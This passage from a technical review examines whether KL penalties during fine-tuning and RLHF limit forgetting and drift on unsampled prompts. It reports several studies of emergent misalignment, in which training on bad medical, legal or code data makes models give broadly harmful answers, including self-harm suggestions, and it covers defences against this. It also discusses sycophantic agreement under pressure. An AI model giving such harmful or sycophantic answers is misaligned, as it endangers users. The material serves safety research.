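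The KL on the training task was a less reliable guide to losses on other tasks. For the two smallest models, the table gives the forward KL on the training task, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points. Supervised training used either the model's own correct answers or those of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model and training task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
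| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Across these 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Much of the scatter comes from mixing tasks whose KL values have very different scales. Within a single task, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks, though each figure is based on only six runs.

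Even these correlations depend heavily on GRPO, which has both the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row. Between the two kinds of supervised training, the run with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows. No single KL value separates safe runs from harmful ones. Llama lost nothing on average after GRPO training on Countdown with a KL of 70.6, but Qwen lost 14 points after training on the knowledge task with a KL of only 3.0.

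Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked for the same relationship in models learning new facts from documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on either invented news stories or biomedical texts, using several forms of fine-tuning. They correlated the KL per token on the training text with the loss on IFEval and on a set of hard math problems. For the news stories, the four correlations ranged from +0.22 to +0.54. For the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55, and the fourth was +0.39.

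Each correlation came from only six runs, a limitation that Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six runs, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these was. Training on the biomedical texts also caused less forgetting than training on the news stories, so there was less forgetting to predict. Llama's IFEval score, for example, was unchanged at 85.25% after plain fine-tuning on the biomedical texts. These results show that the relationship in *RL's Razor* can be hard to detect in ordinary fine-tuning, but they do not refute it.

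Two other groups found that models can forget a great deal even when trained on-policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied self-distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns to match, token by token, a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information, such as a correct solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. With GRPO, the model ended above its starting score in every category they evaluated. With self-distillation from a frozen teacher, its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, and with a rapidly updated teacher, the model collapsed after the third task.

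On-policy data is therefore not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues prove that self-distillation moves the policy at least as far in KL as the nearest policy with the same success rate. This would explain the extra forgetting if a larger KL causes more forgetting, but they assume that link, taking it from *RL's Razor*, so their result is not independent evidence for it. They measured drift in weights and response embeddings.

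In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found substantial forgetting under standard reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier studies understated forgetting by using old benchmarks that the models had probably seen in their original training. They also argue that the KL on a new task can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when that task's prompts are distributed much like those of the old tasks. If so, the KL is least informative about the prompts that differ most from the training set.

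The evidence supports a limited form of the first claim. Among runs on the same task, a larger KL usually goes with more average forgetting, especially when the runs differ as much as reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning do. KL is a poor basis for comparing different tasks or for ranking methods that drift by similar amounts.

### From average forgetting to individual prompts

The third claim requires a different kind of evidence, because each point on the plots in *RL's Razor* is a whole run. A close fit means that average forgetting varies with KL from run to run, but it doesn't show how the forgetting is distributed among prompts within a run. Suppose two models start with perfect scores on a hundred equally weighted kinds of question. One then loses a percentage point of accuracy on every kind, and the other loses all its accuracy on one kind. Their average losses are identical,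 so they would occupy the same point on the plot if their KL on the training prompts were also the same.

An average can hide large losses on individual tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, self-distillation on mathematics raised the mean score over ten benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.3%, because large gains in mathematics outweighed losses elsewhere. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles and from 62.9% to 58.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across their experiments, the largest drops tended to occur on tasks moderately far from the training data, while the closest and furthest tasks mostly improved. A single KL value for a run cannot show which tasks improved and which got worse.

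Padmanabhan and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on news stories lowered its average over seven benchmarks by 8.0 points, but its mathematics score fell by 25.4 points while its score on multi-step reasoning about stories rose slightly. The largest losses were in skills the model had gained after pre-training. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between that gain and the later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98 in the four models tested. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests largely after pre-training, so refusal may be similarly fragile, although these benchmarks did not measure it.

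Breaking an average down into more benchmarks helps, but each benchmark is still an average over questions. If a model starts getting one question wrong and another right, its accuracy stays the same. A response can also change a lot in tone, advice or willingness to comply without changing a score for correctness. Benchmarks also don't directly measure behaviour on prompts they leave out.

Even a perfect correlation would not bound the drift on other prompts. In the earlier example of a user pressing for agreement, changing $\beta$ moves the drift on the training prompts and on the strong-pressure prompt together. Runs with different values of $\beta$ would therefore lie on one smooth curve, and the average KL would predict the drift on the unsampled prompt exactly. Yet a tiny average KL would still correspond to a large change under strong pressure. The curve is specific to that prompt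 and that set of rewards, so no one could draw it without first measuring behaviour under strong pressure.

A guarantee for an old task requires a measurement on that task. Luo and colleagues prove that if rewards on the old task vary by at most $B$ and responses have at most $H$ tokens, then

$$|\text{change in average reward}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the forward KL per token, averaged over the old task's prompts and the old policy's responses to them. With 500-token responses, an average of 0.0001 nats per token and rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward can change by at most 0.16. The KL on the new task's prompts does not appear in the formula. The bound limits the change in reward averaged over old prompts, so it applies to a particular old prompt only if it is computed for that prompt alone.

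Su and Zhang (2026) show in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* that individual outcomes are difficult to guarantee. They fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked 64 protected facts in each setting. For each fact they measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten once its margin falls below zero.

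Before the test runs, they made small changes to the weights along a reference run and measured the effect on every margin. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new small changes well, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 at their standard learning rate. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one they had checked the linear model on. They also prove that local measurements alone cannot determine what happens further away, because two systems can behave identically near the starting point and still give very different probabilities of a later event.

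Su and Zhang obtained bounds for some facts. Their method measures how much a fact's sensitivity to weight changes varies during the reference run, and certifies the fact only if this variation is smaller than the distance between the fact's margin and a boundary near zero. The bounds held in all 112 settings they tested. A simpler version that left out the variation certified many more facts but failed in 14 settings. They tested only short runs of 40 or 80 steps with plain gradient descent, and each certificate depended on repeated measurements of the fact it covered. The KL on training prompts includes no such measurement for an unsampled prompt.

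## Does a penalty on narrow training prompts prevent change on unrelated ones?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to do this, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. One suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Broad harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset is called *emergent misalignment*. It is a good test of the KL penalty because the training prompts are narrow and the change on other prompts can be large.

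Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They note that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with training data as innocent-looking as lists of numbers. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that a model needs a smaller weight change to become broadly misaligned than to become misaligned only on the narrow task. If so, training on the narrow task tends to produce the broad change unless something else in the loss opposes it.

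### A penalty on the harmful data itself

Kaczér and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and added a KL term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is low when the model gives the supplied answers high probability. The KL term compares the model with its original version $\theta_0$ on the same training examples, so it doesn't measure change on any other prompt. The responses used to estimate the KL come from the dataset here, whereas in RLHF the policy generates them.

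The four datasets covered code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice, and each contained 6,000 subtly harmful answers to innocent requests. Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 of them for one epoch. They then asked it eight general questions in three formats, for a total of 24. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They measured how well the model had learned the narrow task using 30 held-out questions from each dataset.

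The table gives the share of misaligned answers without the penalty and with $\lambda=0.1$.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Narrow task, no penalty | Narrow task, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

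The penalty removed more than 90% of the misaligned general answers in each case, even though it was computed only on the narrow data. But after legal, medical and security training with the penalty, the model still gave misaligned answers to general questions roughly 20 to 30 times as often as before fine-tuning, when the rate was 0.08%. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed a similar pattern, with legal training making 40.83% of its general answers misaligned without the penalty and 5.83% with it.

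The narrow figures probably understate how much the penalty weakened the training, because they exclude incoherent answers. These made up 32% of the narrow medical answers without the penalty and under 4% with it. If some of these were also harmful, the penalty reduced harmful advice by more than the measured fall from 51.73% to 35.77%.

### Wider reach or less learning

The penalty could have worked by pulling the model's general answers back toward the original model's through the shared weights, while leaving the narrow behaviour in place. It could also have made the model learn less of everything, so less change spread to other prompts. In that case, a developer could protect other prompts only by having the model learn much less of the new task.

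Measured from the original model's rates, the penalised model kept only about 8% of the rise in misaligned general answers on every dataset. It kept more of the rise on the narrow task, from 31% for security to 69% for medical advice. The two effects therefore did not shrink in proportion. The difference is clearest at lower penalties, which Kaczér and colleagues tested in a separate series of runs:

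| $\lambda$ | Code: general | Code: narrow | Medical: general | Medical: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01% | 51.60% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1.0 | 0.04% | 5.68% | 0.00% | 0.79% |

At $\lambda=0.03$, the penalty removed 87% of the misaligned general answers after training on code and barely affected the narrow task. After medical training, it removed about half, with no loss on the narrow task. The effect was weaker for legal advice, where the general rate fell by 27% and the narrow rate by 14%. At $\lambda=0.3$ and above, the model learned little of any narrow task, which could by itself explain the low general rates.

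If the narrow score has a ceiling, the results at 0.03 could come from less learning, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that the penalty reaches other prompts. Suppose training moves a single quantity $w$ from 0 to 1, and the log-odds of a harmful answer are $-4+8w$ on narrow prompts and $-7+5w$ on general ones. A full run gives harmful answers 98% of the time on narrow prompts and 12% on general prompts. A run that stops at $w=0.8$ gives 92% and 4.7%. Learning a fifth less therefore lowers general misalignment by 60% but the narrow score by only 7%.

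The real scores may have had such a ceiling. On code and medical advice, the narrow rate stayed close to 52% under many of the milder defences. A run without the penalty, stopped early at the same narrow score, would help separate the two explanations, but the five types of defence that Kaczér and colleagues tested did not include early stopping.

Code is also a special case. Training on *secure* code raised misaligned general answers from 0.08% to 1.34% and made 10.68% of general answers incoherent, so some of the damage from training on insecure code probably came from fine-tuning on any code. A light penalty was very effective against this sort of damage. At $\lambda=0.01$, incoherent general answers fell from 18.99% to 1.38%. On the other three datasets, training on harmless answers made at most 0.33% of general answers misaligned, and light penalties on the harmful data helped much less.

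A constraint on the narrow data doesn't always have this effect. Kaczér and colleagues also penalised changes in the model's internal activations on the same examples. With coefficients from 0.01 to 1, this penalty barely changed the results on either the general questions or the narrow task.

### The cost on harmless tasks

If the penalty limits learning in general, it should also interfere with harmless tasks, especially those that require outputs very different from the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues built a set of arithmetic problems to test this. The symbols have their usual meanings in the easiest version, but their meanings are swapped in the others, so a plus sign might mean "multiply".

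| Version | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual meanings | 40.82% | 37.00% | 48.20% |
| Swapped, version 1 | 0.00% | 30.00% | 0.00% |
| Swapped, version 2 | 1.00% | 34.30% | 1.00% |
| Swapped, version 3 | 0.00% | 37.68% | 0.00% |

With the penalty, the model learned none of the swapped versions. But the penalty did no harm on questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 41.60%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.55%. Each answer is a phrase from the passage, and only an exact match counts. Part of what the model had to learn may have been to reply with just the phrase, which is a smaller change than learning new arithmetic.

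The form of the loss does not make the arithmetic failure inevitable. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct one-token answer a probability of one in a million. If the two terms of the loss have equal weight per token before the KL term is multiplied by $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is lowest when that answer has a probability of about 69% with reverse KL or 91% with forward KL. The KL term may therefore have had more weight than $\lambda$ alone would give it, for example if the code summed it over tokens but averaged the cross-entropy.

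The same coefficient restrains a policy much more under the RLHF objective. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward one point higher for the new answer, the optimal policy would give that answer a probability of only 2%. This is because cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the supplied answer approaches zero, while the reward for an answer is fixed. So the values of $\lambda$ in this study are a poor guide to the values of $\beta$ that would have the same effect in reinforcement learning.

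*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats penalty strength as a trade-off between learning a task and suppressing an unwanted trait. Its method decays the penalty during fine-tuning instead of holding it constant.

### Mixing in general data

Another defence changed the data without changing the loss. Kaczér and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with ordinary helpful replies to harmless requests on many subjects, making the dataset 5% larger. The table compares this defence with the KL penalty on the general questions. For the last column, they chose the added examples more carefully.

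| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | 5% random general data | 5% selected general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.30% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 2.33% | 0.79% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 4.42% | 1.48% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 1.38% | 1.26% |

They selected examples using models they had deliberately misaligned by training them on the *other* harmful datasets. They preferred replies to which these models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and filtered out refusals, which had tended to make the trained model less coherent.

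Unlike the KL penalty, adding general data to training barely reduced performance on the narrow task. With either random or selected examples, the model kept at least 93% of the score it reached without protection on every dataset. Adding even 1% random data, or roughly 50 examples, cut the rate of misaligned answers to general questions after legal training from 25.29% to 12.42%. So the model can learn the narrow behaviour without most of the broad change if training includes some prompts from outside the narrow domain. Penalties computed on other domains rely on the same idea.

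With the selected general examples, between 11% and 15% of answers to the general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty. The unprotected models gave incoherent answers between 11% and 23% of the time, so most of the incoherence came from the harmful datasets.

All the figures for misaligned answers come from single runs, and results could vary substantially between runs. For legal advice at $\lambda=0.1$, the paper gives a general rate of 2.21% in its main results and 2.96% in the experiments that vary the penalty. Large reductions, such as the fall from 25% to 2%, are much larger than this difference, but small differences between defences may be noise. Eight questions in three formats cover very few of the prompts that users send, and they could miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues.

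### Earlier results from RLHF

Kaczér and colleagues' penalty protected unrelated prompts fairly well, but an older reinforcement learning experiment had less encouraging results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts from its customers. RLHF made people prefer the model's answers but lowered its scores on several public language benchmarks.

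Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could recover the lost scores. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times the default, with the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference. Scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP, never fully recovered, even though the penalty was strong enough to sharply reduce the reward on held-out customer prompts. Results were similar when the reference was the model from which reinforcement learning started.

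Mixing in pretraining text worked better. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that increased the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

In these tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a coefficient $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and a suitable value did so with little reduction in reward. The final setting was 27.8 for models of all sizes. The table gives scores for the smallest models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

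| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 55.0% | 53.0% | 55.9% |

At 175 billion parameters, the SQuAD score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 under RLHF and returned to 69.9 when the pretraining text was added. Adding the text did not fully reverse the declines on DROP and translation. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell slightly below GPT-3's even with the pretraining text.

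They concluded that the pretraining data was critical for maintaining the old abilities. This agrees with Kaczér and colleagues' results for general data, although the added text preserved abilities in InstructGPT and prevented harmful answers in the later study. Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of coverage, because the extra text also supplies new training signal, whereas a KL penalty only pulls the model toward what a reference model already does.

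In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, then tested it on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation. They tried $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and found that a larger KL penalty reduced some of the forgetting on these tasks. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF was much more effective, preserving more of the old abilities for the same reward.

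The quadratic approximation gives one possible reason. Averaging the two sets of weights equally halves the weight change in every direction, so for small changes it cuts the KL on every prompt to about a quarter. A KL penalty mainly shrinks changes in directions that affect the training prompts and can leave a change that affects only other prompts. Averaging also gives up some of the reward, so how the two methods compare depends on which directions produced the reward.

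In another experiment, with a different RLHF algorithm, Lin and colleagues replayed pretraining text alongside the RLHF data. Even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, replay beat weight averaging only on reading comprehension. They suggest that the replayed text was too small a part of the pretraining data to cover every ability. General data can therefore protect the kinds of prompts it represents well without protecting others.

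Alibaba's developers reported a better result when they trained the first Qwen chat models in 2023. With $\beta=0.04$ and their reward model, they found the KL penalty strong enough to prevent losses on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, including common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension. OpenAI had seen its most persistent losses in reading comprehension, so how well the penalty protects other abilities seems to depend on the model, the reward and the training prompts. Alibaba still added gradients from pretraining text to reduce forgetting. Its developers warned that too much weight on that text impeded alignment, while too little had only a marginal effect.

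### Varying the penalty in recent reinforcement learning

A closer counterpart to Kaczér and colleagues' experiment would train a model with reinforcement learning on a narrow harmful task, vary $\beta$, and count misaligned answers to general questions. The mathematics runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* have a similar design but measure accuracy rather than misalignment. In those runs, a larger $\beta$ also lowered scores on the science questions, so the penalty affected results on prompts outside $D$. This could be because the mathematics training improved reasoning that also helps with science, and a stronger penalty limited that improvement.

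Kaczér and colleagues varied $\beta$ in reinforcement learning too, but only to see how it affected the task being learned. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics with GRPO and averaged the results over three random seeds:

| Training | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| $\beta=0$ | 90.7% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 87.7% |
| $\beta=0.3$ | 78.3% |
| $\beta=1.0$ | 61.3% |

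A penalty of $\beta=0.1$ lowered accuracy by only 3 points here, although $\lambda=0.1$ had completely prevented the model from learning the altered arithmetic in supervised training. The original model could already solve two-thirds of these problems, so it had much less to change. At $\beta=1$ the model ended below its starting accuracy.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why an ordinary KL penalty opposes learning on the prompts it covers. For answers that are either correct or incorrect, it splits the forward KL into three parts. The first measures the change in the total probability of correct answers, and the other two measure changes within the correct and incorrect groups. Improving accuracy increases the first part. The paper proves that both forward and reverse KL therefore keep the optimal accuracy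 below 100% whenever the reference model is imperfect.

With reverse KL and a reward of 1 for correct answers, if a model starts at 10% accuracy, the optimal policy is 45% accurate at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.1$ it is over 99.9% accurate, so in theory the loss of accuracy can be negligible when the penalty is small. The paper's method penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the policy can become more accurate without being penalised for it. In the paper's experiments, this method gave a better balance between learning new tasks and keeping old abilities.

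Other recent experiments varied $\beta$ without testing clearly unrelated prompts. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained a 150-million-parameter model on school mathematics. With $\beta=0.001$, the model soon wrote nearly all its solutions in one style of computer code. With a stronger penalty, $\beta=0.01$, it kept some solutions in ordinary language and reached similar accuracy. However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

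*ARMOR* (2026) restarted training from the best checkpoint of a run whose validation scores had later declined, and varied the penalty for moving away from that checkpoint. It found that a reverse KL penalty was not enough to keep training stable while performance improved. The policy collapsed onto some ways of reasoning and dropped others that generalised, which raised the forward KL much more than the reverse KL. So a reverse KL penalty can fail to preserve useful behaviour even on the kind of task it covers.

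## What changes when other prompts are added to the penalty?

A developer who wants to keep the policy close to the reference model on prompts outside $D$ can add some of those prompts to the penalty. Training then penalizes differences between the two models' responses to the added prompts, without rewarding the responses.

### The extended objective

Let $A$ be the distribution of added prompts and $\lambda$ the coefficient on their penalty. The objective becomes

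$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}_x]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[\mathrm{KL}_x]$$

The two penalties add up to a single penalty with coefficient $\beta+\lambda$, averaged over a mixture of $D$ and $A$. A prompt outside both sets still has zero weight in this average.

If the optimiser could set each prompt's row independently, the best row for a prompt found only in $A$ would equal the reference model's for any $\lambda$ above zero, because only the penalty applies to that prompt. In a network, prompts share weights, so training on the reward for $D$ can also change the model's outputs on $A$. How closely the model matches the reference on $A$ therefore depends on the size of $\lambda$ and on which prompts the developer adds.

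In the two-weight model of a user pressing for agreement, the optimal policy with $\beta=0.05$ agreed 99.5% of the time under strong pressure, which training never sampled. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees after the developer adds one kind of prompt to the penalty with $\lambda=0.05$.

| Added prompts | No pressure | Mild pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 76.9% | 99.5% |
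| No pressure | 52.5% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Strong pressure | 55.2% | 54.2% | 50.1% |

Adding more prompts without pressure to the penalty makes the drift under strong pressure slightly worse, because the extra penalty shrinks the first weight and the second grows to keep the rewarded behaviour under mild pressure. Adding strong-pressure prompts almost restores the reference model's 50%, but it also removes most of the rewarded change under mild pressure, because one weight controls the policy's behaviour under both mild and strong pressure. A larger network might be able to keep the rewarded change under mild pressure without drifting under strong pressure.

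The developer must also choose which responses to compute the KL on. For forward KL, the reference model can generate responses once for training to reuse, but for reverse KL, the policy must keep generating new ones as it changes. The developer can also use supplied text and compare the two models' predictions at each token.

Adding other prompts to the penalty can require little extra computation. In experiments from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, each step combined 64 rewarded chat prompts with 16 mathematics prompts that were used only for a KL penalty.

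### Teaching bad medical advice alone

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning to test whether a model could learn a narrow harmful behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

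GPT-4o wrote the added set. For each medical question, it was given a good and a bad answer and asked for a closely parallel example in another domain, such as finance. The model was then trained on the bad medical advice, with a penalty on its KL from the original model on the parallel examples. The KL was computed over a mixture of good and bad answers, so it also compared the two models partway through harmful text.

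With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. It could therefore learn the narrow behaviour as fully without becoming misaligned on general questions. Those questions came from a separate evaluation set, which is some evidence that the penalty also prevented misaligned answers to prompts it didn't include.

### Why plain training finds the broad solution

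If the narrow solution exists, there must be a reason plain fine-tuning doesn't find it. Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms, all trained at layer 24: a single vector added to the model's activations, a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

They called a solution efficient if it reached a low loss with small weights. To measure this, they rescaled each set of learned weights to a range of sizes and calculated the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed larger weights than the general solutions to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

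To measure stability, they replaced the learned weights $x$ with

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ sets its share. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three forms.

One possible explanation, which Turner and colleagues suggested but had not yet tested, is that a narrowly misaligned model has to recognise medical questions, and its cross-entropy loss is high when it fails to. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives the supplied bad answer a probability of 90% on every medical question. Its average loss is 0.105. A narrow model gives the answer a probability of 95% on most questions, but fails to recognise 2% of them and gives it only 0.1% there. Its average loss is higher, at 0.188, even though it does better on 98% of the questions.

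They also found that the general solution had about twice the narrow solution's KL from the original model, on both medical and general questions. A penalty on the medical data alone would therefore favour the narrow solution somewhat. This may partly explain why Kaczér and colleagues' penalty on the harmful data itself reduced general misalignment so much.

### Removing the penalty and scaling the weights

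When Turner and colleagues removed the added penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became generally misaligned again, with both the single vector and the LoRA adapters. A developer who drops the added prompts for a later round of training on similar data could therefore lose the protection. The experiment doesn't show whether later training on unrelated data would have the same effect.

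With weaker penalties, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned weights. Training had moved these models in the direction of general misalignment, but not far enough to produce misaligned answers. With stronger penalties, scaling up the weights did not make the models generally misaligned.

For example, suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are $-9+3a$, where $a$ multiplies the learned weights. At $a=1$, the model gives misaligned answers 0.25% of the time, and a sample of 100 answers has a 78% chance of containing none. The KL from the original model is only 0.005 nats, so a moderate penalty does little to prevent the change. Tripling the learned weights, to $a=3$, makes half the answers misaligned.

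For the single vector, the most effective narrow model used a penalty coefficient of one million, whereas other experiments with added prompts used 1 or less. A coefficient from one setup is therefore a poor guide to another, and the scaling test checks more directly whether the penalty was strong enough.

### Adding examples instead of a penalty

Turner and colleagues also mixed the bad medical advice with good advice from other domains. The model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. To remove general misalignment completely, they had to cut the bad advice to a twelfth of the data, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

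In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to protect its other behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered alignment on general questions. Giving the examples more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance between the two, and was one of the two best of the seven methods they compared.

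Kaczér and colleagues, by contrast, had good results from mixing in 5% general data. Part of the disagreement may come from who wrote the added answers. If the reference model writes them, imitating them is equivalent on average to a forward KL penalty:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+H\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

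The last term is the reference model's entropy, which training cannot change. If the answers come from a source other than the reference model, imitating them pulls the model toward that source's habits. Azarbal and colleagues used answers from another source and note that some were not especially well aligned. Mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better.

Training a model to imitate the reference model's answers in small batches can still cause drift. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own responses to Tülu 3 prompts. The model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, fell at every practical learning rate. This is probably because each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the update is not zero even when the model already matches the reference. Comparing the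 two models' token probabilities directly avoids this problem because the gradient is zero whenever they agree.

### How far the protection extends

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* measured protection on prompts increasingly different from those added to the penalty. The researchers trained Qwen3 models first on mathematics and then on chat. During the chat stage, they penalised the KL only on 512 prompts from the mathematics training set. Chat training without a penalty reduced mathematics accuracy, and the table gives the share of that loss that forward KL prevented. The last column gives the improvement in chat as a share of the improvement without a penalty.

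| Model | Held-out problems from the same source | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Chat improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60% | 89% | 64% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 81% | 50% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 39% | 12% | 102% |

The penalty preserved accuracy on problems that training had never sampled, with little harm to chat performance. In the two larger models, the protection was weaker on the other benchmarks, and weakest on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The percentages for the 4-billion-parameter model are less certain because chat training without a penalty cut its average mathematics accuracy by only about 20%, compared with 91% in the smallest model.

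Reverse KL was much less reliable than forward KL. It prevented an average of 68% of the loss in the smallest model and 26% in the middle one, but the largest model forgot more than it did with no penalty. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because the researchers used a coefficient of 0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL, and chose both values by testing a few settings on the middle model.

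Azarbal and colleagues found a narrower effect in a second experiment. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to confirm users' correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, and it began to confirm incorrect answers too. To prevent this, they used examples in which the assistant corrects a false claim about a capital city. In follow-up tests, only examples about greatest common divisors reduced the false confirmations on those problems. Results varied considerably across the six training seeds.

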